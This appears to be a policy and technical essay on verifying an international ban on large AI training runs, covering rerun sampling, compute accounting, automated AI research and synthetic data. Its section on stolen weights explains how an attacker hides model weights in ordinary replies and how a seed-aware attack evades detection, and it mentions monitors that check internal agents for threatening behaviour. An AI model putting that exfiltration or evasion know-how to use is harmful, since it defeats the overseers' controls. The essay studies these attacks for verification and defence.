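If one declared job in a thousand is false, checking 3,000 jobs at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of finding at least one false job. If the fraction of false jobs is ten times smaller, the same chance requires about ten times as many checks. A larger facility does not need a larger sample if the fraction of false jobs is the same.

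The facility with 1,000 H100s described earlier handles about 30 million exchanges a day, so checking 3,000 would cover one in 10,000. Rerunning those 3,000 takes 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 70 minutes on two H100s at 10% utilisation. If the operator kept falsifying one job in a thousand, a second day of checks would raise the chance of catching at least one falsified job to 99.75%.

An operator would try to break the assumptions behind the formula. The most important assumption is that the log is complete, because recomputation cannot detect a training run that was left out of the log, however many checks inspectors make. The formula also depends on the operator not knowing the sample in advance, so inspectors should receive the hash of the complete log before they choose which entries to check.

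Giving every job an equal chance of being checked can also mislead inspectors. A training run disguised as one large simulation would be one of 30 million jobs, so 3,000 checks would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore choose jobs with probability proportional to the chip time they used. If a disguised run took up 1% of the facility's chip time, 300 checks would then have a 95% chance of including it.

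Finally, a check may fail to expose a false job. If checks expose only half of the false jobs they sample, the chance of catching at least one with 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. An AI chip splits long sums among many circuits, and the order can depend on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

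These tiny differences can change a reply. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then chooses partly at random. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can generate the same numbers. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If "stable" has a total of 2.31 and "steady" has 2.30, a rounding difference could reverse their order. If "steady" had only 0.40, rounding would be very unlikely to explain why it was chosen.

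Token-DiFR, a fixed-seed method from 2025, reruns the declared model with the declared seed and measures how plausible each recorded token is, given normal rounding differences. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that, within 300 tokens of output, it can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits. Inspectors could use it to catch an operator serving an unregistered version. The rerun also takes less computing time than the original job, because the checker already has the whole reply and can process it in one pass, like a prompt. This is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the reply.

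Other methods have more serious drawbacks. Cryptographic proofs would make rerunning unnecessary, but for a model the size of LLaMA-2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Comparing a model's internal values takes much less computation, but an operator could write any text it liked and compute matching values afterwards.

### Stolen weights and hidden training

Rinberg and colleagues developed their checks to detect theft of a model's parameters (its weights). An attacker who controls a server can leak the weights inside ordinary replies by choosing between plausible tokens to represent a 0 or a 1. Under a ban, someone could use this method to move a restricted model from an inspected facility to chips that nobody monitors.

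The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. A one-terabyte model that an attacker could otherwise steal in a day would take more than 200 days.

The error rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-positive rate below 1% in their abstract but 0.01% in their list of contributions. The check classifies individual tokens, so if half of the example facility's 61 billion daily tokens were output, checking every output token would flag about 3 million honest tokens a day at the lower rate and 300 million at the higher one.

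A single odd token is weak evidence, and a patient thief could stay within the normal range. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that combines evidence from many replies. The method first measures how often mismatches occur in 250 honest replies, both in near ties between the top tokens and where the gap between them is wide. An evidence score then starts at 1 and grows if mismatches become more frequent than in those replies, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. With these settings, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however long monitoring continues.

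This guarantee is much more useful than a fixed error rate per check. If 100,000 chips were in 12,500 servers with one monitor each, inspectors could expect no more than about 125 of the monitors ever to raise a false alarm. But the guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration. An operator that updated its software every month might need to recalibrate every month, and each monitor would have a new 1% risk of a false alarm each time.

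When attackers did not know the seed, the method detected all 1,000 simulated streams of leaking replies on each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in near ties, where honest mismatches are common. One such attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked 0.03 bits per token and raised no alarm within 250 replies. At that rate, the example facility would leak about 116 megabytes a day. Stealing its 140-gigabyte model would therefore take more than three years, but a password would leak almost at once.

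Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 detector, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous. It flagged every honest stream in the comparison and missed every attack by someone without the seed. The test was somewhat harsh, because the earlier paper had let operators choose the alarm rule. It still suggests that inspectors should not use the token classifier alone as an alarm.

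Both studies tested whether recorded replies came from the declared model, and neither looked for hidden training. An operator could run the declared model on 900 chips while training a prohibited model on another 100, and all the replies would pass. The checks might catch an operator that secretly fine-tuned its chatbot and served the new version to customers, but they would miss one that kept the new version to itself.

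### Approving and rerunning a training run

As described earlier, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, which requires disclosed code and data, methods from the Technique Whitelist, and written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Article IV also requires the operator to estimate the run's total FLOP, and either inspector can demand changes before consenting. The Technical Body approves in advance a set of small changes that engineers may make during the run, and the operator reports each one it uses. The Technical Body can also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model).

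Inspectors can check the FLOP estimate themselves. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 1,000 H100s would finish in about 58 hours. If the chips stayed busy for a week, the operator would have to explain what else the chips had been running.

Approval covers only a plan, so inspectors also have to check that the operator followed it. They could load one checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints, rerunning ten of the intervals would take about 1% of the original computation. Inspectors could check a weather simulation in much the same way, by rerunning it from one saved state to the next.

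However, random reruns are unlikely to find a single false interval. An operator could join parts of two different runs and present them as one. Only the interval at the join would be false, so ten reruns would have a 1% chance of including it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking every interval with tests that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

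An operator could also hide the parameters of a finished model in the training data and write code that copies them out instead of learning anything. The rerun would still match perfectly. Inspectors could require the code to follow the usual structure of a training step, with a simple rule for updating the parameters. They could also require the data to be in a verifiably random order, which would defeat attacks that depend on a particular sequence. Random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments.

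### Accounting for all the computing time

Since recomputation cannot find work that is missing from the log, inspectors also need to know whether the declared jobs explain all the time the chips were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this compute accounting. One version uses the following formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

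The example facility has 24,000 chip-hours a day and declares 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP of daily inference. An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP an hour at full FP16 speed. At 10% utilisation, the declared work would take all 24,000 chip-hours. If a well-run facility could reach 30%, the same work would take only 8,000. At the training speed the MIRI draft assumes, the operator could use the other 16,000 chip-hours a day to reach the Strict Threshold in about 18 days.

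The result therefore depends heavily on how efficient inspectors assume the operator is. Utilisation in practice ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to the RAND paper. Assuming a low figure leaves room for hidden training, while assuming a high one makes honest but inefficient operators seem to be hiding something. The paper suggests giving those operators technical help to meet the assumed standard. Inspectors could narrow the range with power measurements, but these also have large errors.

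Accounting from outside the chip thus suits agreements that can tolerate some unexplained computation. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% of computation is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days.

Chips could also keep their own records. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the chip used and how many chip-hours the job took. A counter that only goes up would reveal whether the operator had deleted any certificates, and inspectors could compare the total chip-hours with the number of chips and how long they had been on. O'Gara and colleagues similarly propose hardware that reports the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques while protecting the developer's secrets.

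They also describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. If inspectors renewed licences only after receiving the certificates, unverified chips would slow down or stop without anyone visiting them. This would automate the rule in Article VII(3) that unverifiable chips must be off. It would also let whoever issues the licences disable a rival's data centres. One remedy in the RAND paper is to require several parties to approve any such action. Another is to let the operator issue its own licences while inspectors watch, which would give inspectors information but no veto.

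Until such chips exist, employees may be the best source on unlogged work. Large AI projects are hard to hide from the many people who build them. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. The RAND paper proposes that companies regularly send staff to an office that inspectors control, so that an employer could not tell who had reported something. This would work less well if AI took over more of the engineering and fewer people had to know about a run.

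An operator has to defeat only one part of the system and would presumably choose the weakest. If rerunning samples had a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration and accounting had a 50% chance of exposing unlogged work, a careful violator would leave the work out of the log. Inspectors would then have about a 50% chance of catching it, however many samples they reran.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

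Full declarations would contain most of what an AI company wants to protect, including its models, code and data. Under Article IV, the Technical Body also shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building, but they can remember technical ideas they see there. The Whitelist should reduce this risk somewhat, because large runs could use only methods that both governments already know about, but it would not protect a company's choice of data.

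Nobody has to read these secrets to rerun a job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that inspectors supply and guard. The operator controls the room around it, blocks radio signals and checks everything that leaves. If the cluster reported only pass or fail for each job, 3,000 checks would release 375 bytes.

Finding chips for the cluster that both sides trust is harder. A rerun matches the original results most closely on the same kind of chip the operator used, so American inspectors might have to rely on Huawei processors and Chinese inspectors on NVIDIA ones. Either could contain a back door. Inspectors could convert the operator's code to run on their own chips, but this would probably increase rounding differences.

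Another option, Confidential Computing, uses protected hardware to run a program that both sides have examined, without showing either side the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined for safety evaluations. According to the RAND paper, attackers could probably break the current versions.

User privacy depends on how inspectors respond to a mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. If inspectors demanded an exact match, 3,000 daily checks would produce roughly 1,200 to 2,600 investigations, and staff might routinely read patients' conversations with a hospital chatbot. Better comparison software would save work and protect privacy.

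The operator would also have to store those conversations. At two bytes per token, the example facility's log would grow by about 122 gigabytes a day. That is easy to store, but the contents are sensitive. The operator could keep the log encrypted on site and delete it once inspectors had finished the day's checks. However, the RAND paper suggests saving some records until better methods of checking them exist, because an operator might hesitate to cheat if inspectors could discover it years later. A hospital would have good reason to object to its conversations being kept that long.

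### What inspectors could use now

Rerunning samples of ordinary inference seems closest to practical use, although the published tests cover models with at most 32 billion parameters. Certificates from chips are much further from practical use. According to the RAND paper's July 2025 assessment, operators could probably get around both on-chip and external monitoring until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

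The paper also addresses an easier task, since it considers thousands of chips running for several months, whereas the MIRI draft requires approval for a run that takes 16 H100s about a week. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform that run's 10^22 FLOP in under two minutes, so accounting with any realistic margin of error would miss it. Reaching the Strict Threshold would take the same data centre 2.8 hours, or 12% of a day's computing time but only 0.4% of a month's. Inspectors would therefore have to account for computing time at least daily to notice a single prohibited run.

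## AI research done by permitted models

Suppose inspectors account for every chip-hour in a data centre and find only registered models answering declared requests. Some of those requests could still ask the models to invent better ways of training AI. The argument that this would defeat a ban has four premises:

1. Models that exist when the ban begins can do useful AI research.
2. Inspected facilities could run very many copies of them.
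3. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs.
4. Researchers can develop those algorithms without large training runs.

If all four are true, permitted inference could bring superintelligence closer without any unlawful training run. Eventually, a training run small enough to be legal or to escape detection might produce a dangerous model.

### What models contributed to AI research in 2026

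Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

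Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

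Anthropic tracks routine work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 by the company's own count, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

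OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

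According to Tom's Hardware, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He may be right, but human-directed research can also defeat a ban if it goes fast enough. In May, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier assessment of this risk for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

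METR then made its own estimate. From August to October, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The table lists this estimate alongside the companies' own figures.

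| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Agents' working time for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | 3.1 days | OpenAI |
| Researchers' output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times (median estimate) | 130 Anthropic employees |
| Working speed with the newest model, October 2026 | Up to 12 times | Anthropic employees in informal polls |
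| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Employees' estimates of their own speed are much higher than METR's estimate for the company as a whole. Some employees probably overestimate, and faster coding also helps less when people are waiting for experiments or decisions.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Taken literally, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying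 the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

On current evidence, existing models speed up AI research considerably when experts direct them, but nobody has shown that they could keep a research programme going without experts.

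### How many copies an inspected facility could run

About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. Suppose each processes 50 tokens a second and the model needs ten times as much computation per token as the 70-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples. At 10% of peak speed, they would need:

- 30,000 agents × 50 tokens = 1.5 million tokens a second
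- 1.5 × 10^6 × 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token = 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 2.1 × 10^18 ÷ (9.9 × 10^13) FLOP/s per chip = about 21,000 H100s

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could run about 140,000 such agents without exceeding any fixed limit in the MIRI draft. An uninspected cluster of 16 H100s could run about 230 agents based on the smaller model.

Agents could do less research than their number suggests, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and often have to wait for people. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An operator with 140,000 agents but only a few experts would probably leave most of the agents idle or working on poorly chosen problems.

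This dependence on people helps inspectors, because a large research programme would still need experts whom they could interview. The dependence would end if models learned to choose good research directions. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showing models the work up to that point and asking for the next step. Another model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Testing only moments when the researcher had gone wrong favours the models, but the increase suggests that they are improving.

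### What faster algorithmic progress would do to the limits

The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a given ability, makes it possible to work out how long a fixed limit might last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's algorithms. It would come within the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP after a hundredfold improvement:

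years = log(100) ÷ (relative pace × log(3))

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend (threefold a year) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.9 times the recent trend | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| One-tenth of the recent trend | 42 years | 84 years |

Once 10^22 FLOP was enough to train the dangerous model, anyone with 16 H100s could do it in about a week without approval. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too if the trend continued.

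The middle row probably overstates what inference alone could do, because METR's figure of 1.9 is for a company that can train large models, test ideas at full scale and give its researchers a better model every few months. A ban would stop all three. The permitted models would stay the same, so they might speed up research once but would not keep accelerating it.

That could change if better algorithms let someone train a legal model that was better at AI research than earlier ones. The new model could then help design its successor within the training limits. The argument is therefore more serious for a ban meant to last decades, like the one in the MIRI draft, than for one meant to last two or three years.

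### Whether researchers could test their ideas

An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until somebody tests it, and the test usually involves training a model. Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this seriously constrains research. OpenAI calls computing power a limit on research that may become more important as AI removes other delays. Anthropic writes that progress depends mostly on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly.

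Many useful experiments are small, though. The comparison of genome models described earlier found a better design with runs no larger than 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a cluster of 16 H100s could finish a 10^20 FLOP experiment in under two hours and about 5,000 of them in a year. None of these experiments would be large enough to need approval. Article VIII might prohibit the research they were part of, but there would be no inspectors in the building.

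Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting many small experiments in a declared facility. If they counted a series of related experiments as one training run, as the draft's definition may allow, a hundred experiments of 10^20 FLOP each would reach the Monitored Threshold. Inspectors could easily tell from power draw if a chatbot service was also running hundreds of short training jobs a day. A shared university facility would be much harder to judge, since it might have good reasons to run that many.

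Small experiments can also mislead, as the safety project's poor results on full-size models show. Researchers under a ban might collect many promising methods without knowing which would work at 10^26 FLOP. A government planning to break out of the agreement might accept that uncertainty. It could have agents develop ideas for years, save the best, and test them at full scale as soon as it left. This would shorten its breakout time while its declared facilities appeared to be complying.

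Some improvements need no training. A researcher can test a new way of prompting a model or organising a team of agents just by running the model, so the experiment would look like any other inference. The draft does not make clear whether its research restrictions cover such methods.

Limits on experiments would therefore slow automated research substantially, but they cannot be the only safeguard.

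### How the date of a ban changes the answer

Scher and colleagues assumed that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption still seems reasonable for those models. Claude Opus 4 did worse on Anthropic's speed test than a skilled researcher would in a day, and Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026.

With the models of late 2026, it no longer seems safe for the draft to simply assume that inference is harmless. A ban that took effect now would leave in use models that already help their developers work faster, though they would be less useful to a small, secret group that could not run large-scale experiments.

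The problem could be much worse by 2028, since OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March of that year. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They want a halt before then, and warn that verifying permitted use would become harder and more expensive as models improved, and might become impossible.

An agreement signed in 2028 could limit its register to the models of 2025, but downloaded copies of later models would remain in circulation.

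### Why useful screening is difficult

IFP, an American policy organisation, proposes that governments set risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications. But AI agents also do their research through inference, so the policy would only work if someone could distinguish inference used for AI research from inference used for other work.

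The difficulty is clearest in programming. A developer at a weather centre might ask a model why a training job on 64 chips keeps crashing, or how to stop the chips from waiting for data. Someone training a forbidden language model could ask the same questions and use the same answers, because both developers train neural networks, often with the same software, and benefit from code that uses less memory or divides work better among chips.

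Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and within about two hours Claude had found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The fix could have been the same for jobs training weather models.

A determined customer could make the difference even harder to see by asking for one function at a time, or by removing every mention of language from the code. An inspector would then need to know where the answers went, which could mean examining the customer's other software and the models the customer trained.

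Automatic sorting by topic works on a large scale when users have no reason to hide their work. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes how Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by field and task. Of the 78,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, about 12,000 (15.2%) were on AI and machine learning. But a topic label does not indicate whether research is forbidden, because machine learning also includes work the draft encourages, such as training a cancer detector.

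Rare violations also produce a large number of false alarms. Take the example facility with its 30 million exchanges a day, and suppose that one in 10,000 serves forbidden research. A classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce:

- Correct alarms: 3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700 a day
- False alarms: about 30 million × 0.01 = 300,000 a day

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Reviewing the false alarms at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours a day, the work of 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts.

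AI companies reduce this burden by having models do most of the reviewing. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's internal agents, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. Both systems look for threatening behaviour by agents whose normal job is AI research, so the figures don't show how well similar monitors would recognise forbidden research among legitimate programming.

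### What screening would cost in privacy

Screening requests requires access to people's questions, documents and code. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped.

Anthropic's study of researchers offers a partial solution. Its system kept only labels such as the field and the task, and discarded hypotheses, data and unpublished results. Inspectors could similarly receive the number of requests in each category and read the content only after an alarm. With the error rates above, they would still read 300,000 innocent exchanges a day.

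If American and Chinese inspectors could read suspicious requests, they would see companies' unpublished designs and possibly government work. A program that both countries had examined could screen requests inside the facility and release only alarms, but someone would still have to investigate the alarms.

Governments could also add topics unrelated to superintelligence to the screen, such as political organising. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could misuse the draft's provisions for monitoring training and tracking researchers, though they believe continued AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Screening what ordinary people ask their chatbots would make such abuse considerably easier.

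### Checks on customers, tools and models

Operators could avoid reading most requests by checking who their customers are. These checks, often called "know your customer" rules after a practice in banking, would let inspectors see whether a former AI laboratory was renting large amounts of inference. Heavy use could itself be a sign of AI research, since few doctors or lawyers would need as much inference as AI researchers do. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

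But many software companies would, and a researcher could divide the work among several accounts. Ansari points out that these checks work better for a few large customers renting chips for long jobs than for huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Customer checks seem most useful for choosing whom to examine more closely.

Limiting the tools that permitted models can use would slow the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and trying again. An operator could let models write code but not start training jobs, so a person would have to move each program to another machine and bring back the results. Agents that could otherwise run hundreds of small experiments overnight would have to wait for that person. Inspectors can check this rule more easily than a user's purpose, because they can examine network connections and software permissions. The rule would also inconvenience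 weather centres and hospitals, though they could apply for exceptions.

Excluding the most capable models would help more, provided the exclusion covered every model useful for AI research. Otherwise, researchers could switch to other models, as they did at OpenAI in August. After the company restricted work with its Astra model, the chip time allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls naturally moves to other research.

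Inspectors could decide which models to exclude by testing their ability to do AI research. A test like Anthropic's could admit models that speed up training code less than a skilled person does in a day, and exclude those that do much better. This would admit Claude Opus 4 but exclude Mythos Preview. The test should include other research tasks and run models with good agent software, because a developer might otherwise train a model to do badly on one familiar problem. Excluding the stronger models would also prevent a lot of useful work outside AI, since a model that is excellent at improving AI code is probably also excellent at improving weather code.

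Most of these measures work only if the operator wants them to. Ansari rates twenty ways to govern inference and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. Controls outside the model, such as monitors and network limits, can still work after fine-tuning, but inspectors would have to operate them or at least verify that they were running.

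### Banning the research itself

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would already make much of this research illegal, whether people or models did it. Its fourth paragraph forbids states from assisting prohibited research by hosting it or by providing controlled tools or chips. This could cover a data centre that knowingly ran research agents. Banning the work would therefore require little new text, but enforcing the ban would require a way to find violations.

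Article IX relies mainly on watching people, through interviews, auditors and records of where researchers work. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher explains why this might be practical. He estimates that leading AI companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that a wider count including hardware companies might reach 100,000. Governments could keep track of that many people, but he adds that this works only while people do most of the research. If models did most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running inference for AI development, which he considers much harder.

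Auditors inside companies could look for both kinds of research. Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Auditors with that access could see what agents were working on and ask staff to explain it. They would be much more likely to recognise disguised AI research than a classifier that saw one request at a time. However, they could cover only a limited number of organisations, and governments would be reluctant to admit them to military facilities.

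A ban on all AI research would be easier to enforce than one with exceptions, but it would also stop the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can be trusted to automate that research. If an agreement allowed models to help with it, inspectors would have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. The two can overlap, as in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, because a better way to supervise a strong model during training could also make the model more useful.

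## Synthetic data and small training runs that feed stronger models

A permitted model can help build a stronger one without doing any research, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. An inspected facility could run a registered chatbot for customers during the day and have it write worked solutions and programs at night. The chips would perform only inference, but developers could later train a new model on the text.

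### Three ways that inference feeds training

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. Trinity Large, a language model from the American company Arcee AI, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the model's training data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages.

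A small model can generate synthetic training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters rephrased web documents into 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours on H100s. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took five to ten times as long and usually produced worse training data. Sixteen H100s could do the smaller model's work in 38 days, so this work would not need an inspected facility.

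Generating the data can take much less computing time than training on it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generation took 26.7% of the total computing time for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, combines distillation with synthetic data. The team trained two helper models on a frontier model's output, then used them to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The helper models generated this text through inference, and the team trained the final models on it in a separate step.

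A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even though the other models had extra training on conversations. It scored lower than other companies' small models on tests of broad knowledge. Training it took about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, an eighteenth of the Monitored Threshold.

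Reinforcement learning also relies on inference, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. To train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, 20 servers generated attempts while eight updated the parameters. Those eight spent 75% of their time waiting for new attempts.

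*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) attributes 87% of the energy used for this version's own post-training to generating attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports a lower share for training another model with 32 billion parameters, with generation taking 49% of the time per training step, or 58% when answers were longer.

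A FLOP threshold does not measure time or energy, and by operations the split looks very different. Olmo's training servers processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the other servers generated the same number:

- Training: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.87 × 10^10) = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP
- Generation: 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.87 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Generation used most of the energy but only about a quarter of the operations, because chips that produce tokens one at a time are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. Generation's share would be higher if the developers discarded many attempts.

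### Which computation counts toward the threshold

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating synthetic data doesn't change any parameters, so it seems to fall outside this definition. The draft lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, but the thresholds apply to training runs. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning probably do count, because they are part of the training process and the definition names reinforcement learning, along with "iterative self-play", in which a model learns by competing against itself.

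Distillation could count as inference or as training. A teacher model that generates all its text in advance is doing ordinary inference, but one that runs alongside the student and supplies a target for every token is arguably part of the training run.

Two hypothetical examples show how much the answer matters. In the first, a teacher model with 70 billion parameters generates 200 billion tokens to train a student model with 7 billion parameters. In the second, a company has a 70-billion-parameter model attempt programming problems and trains it on the attempts that pass a test. If 5% pass and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, a million correct solutions require 20 million attempts, or 100 billion tokens, of which the model trains on only 5 billion.

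| Example | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | If only training counts | If both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student learns from a larger teacher | 8.4 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^22 | Exempt | Needs approval |
| Model learns from its own correct solutions | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 | Exempt | Needs approval |
| Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 | Exempt | Exempt |

The example facility with 1,000 H100s could generate the student model's training data in just over three days at its normal rate of 61 billion tokens a day.

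The last row is a bigger problem for the draft, because a stricter definition would not solve it. Even if Olmo's developers had discarded two of every three attempts, the total would have been only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised scores by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning and 8 to 13 points on following instructions. Anyone could train an old model of this size in a similar way without approval. This version's own post-training took about 97,000 GPU-hours, which is eight months on 16 H100s or four days on 1,000.

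The EU counts more broadly. Recital 111 of the AI Act expressly includes the generation of synthetic data, though Caputo thinks the Act's wording on cumulative training compute would have to be stretched quite far to cover the new sources of ability. Aguirre's count also includes the compute used to train the teacher model.

Adopting Aguirre's count in the MIRI draft would effectively ban distillation from large models. If a teacher took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting that compute toward its students would put even the smallest student above the Strict Threshold. Counting only the inference used to generate the data is more workable, but developers reuse data. If a hundred laboratories downloaded the same synthetic dataset, inspectors would have to count all the compute used to generate it toward each laboratory's total or decide how to divide it among them.

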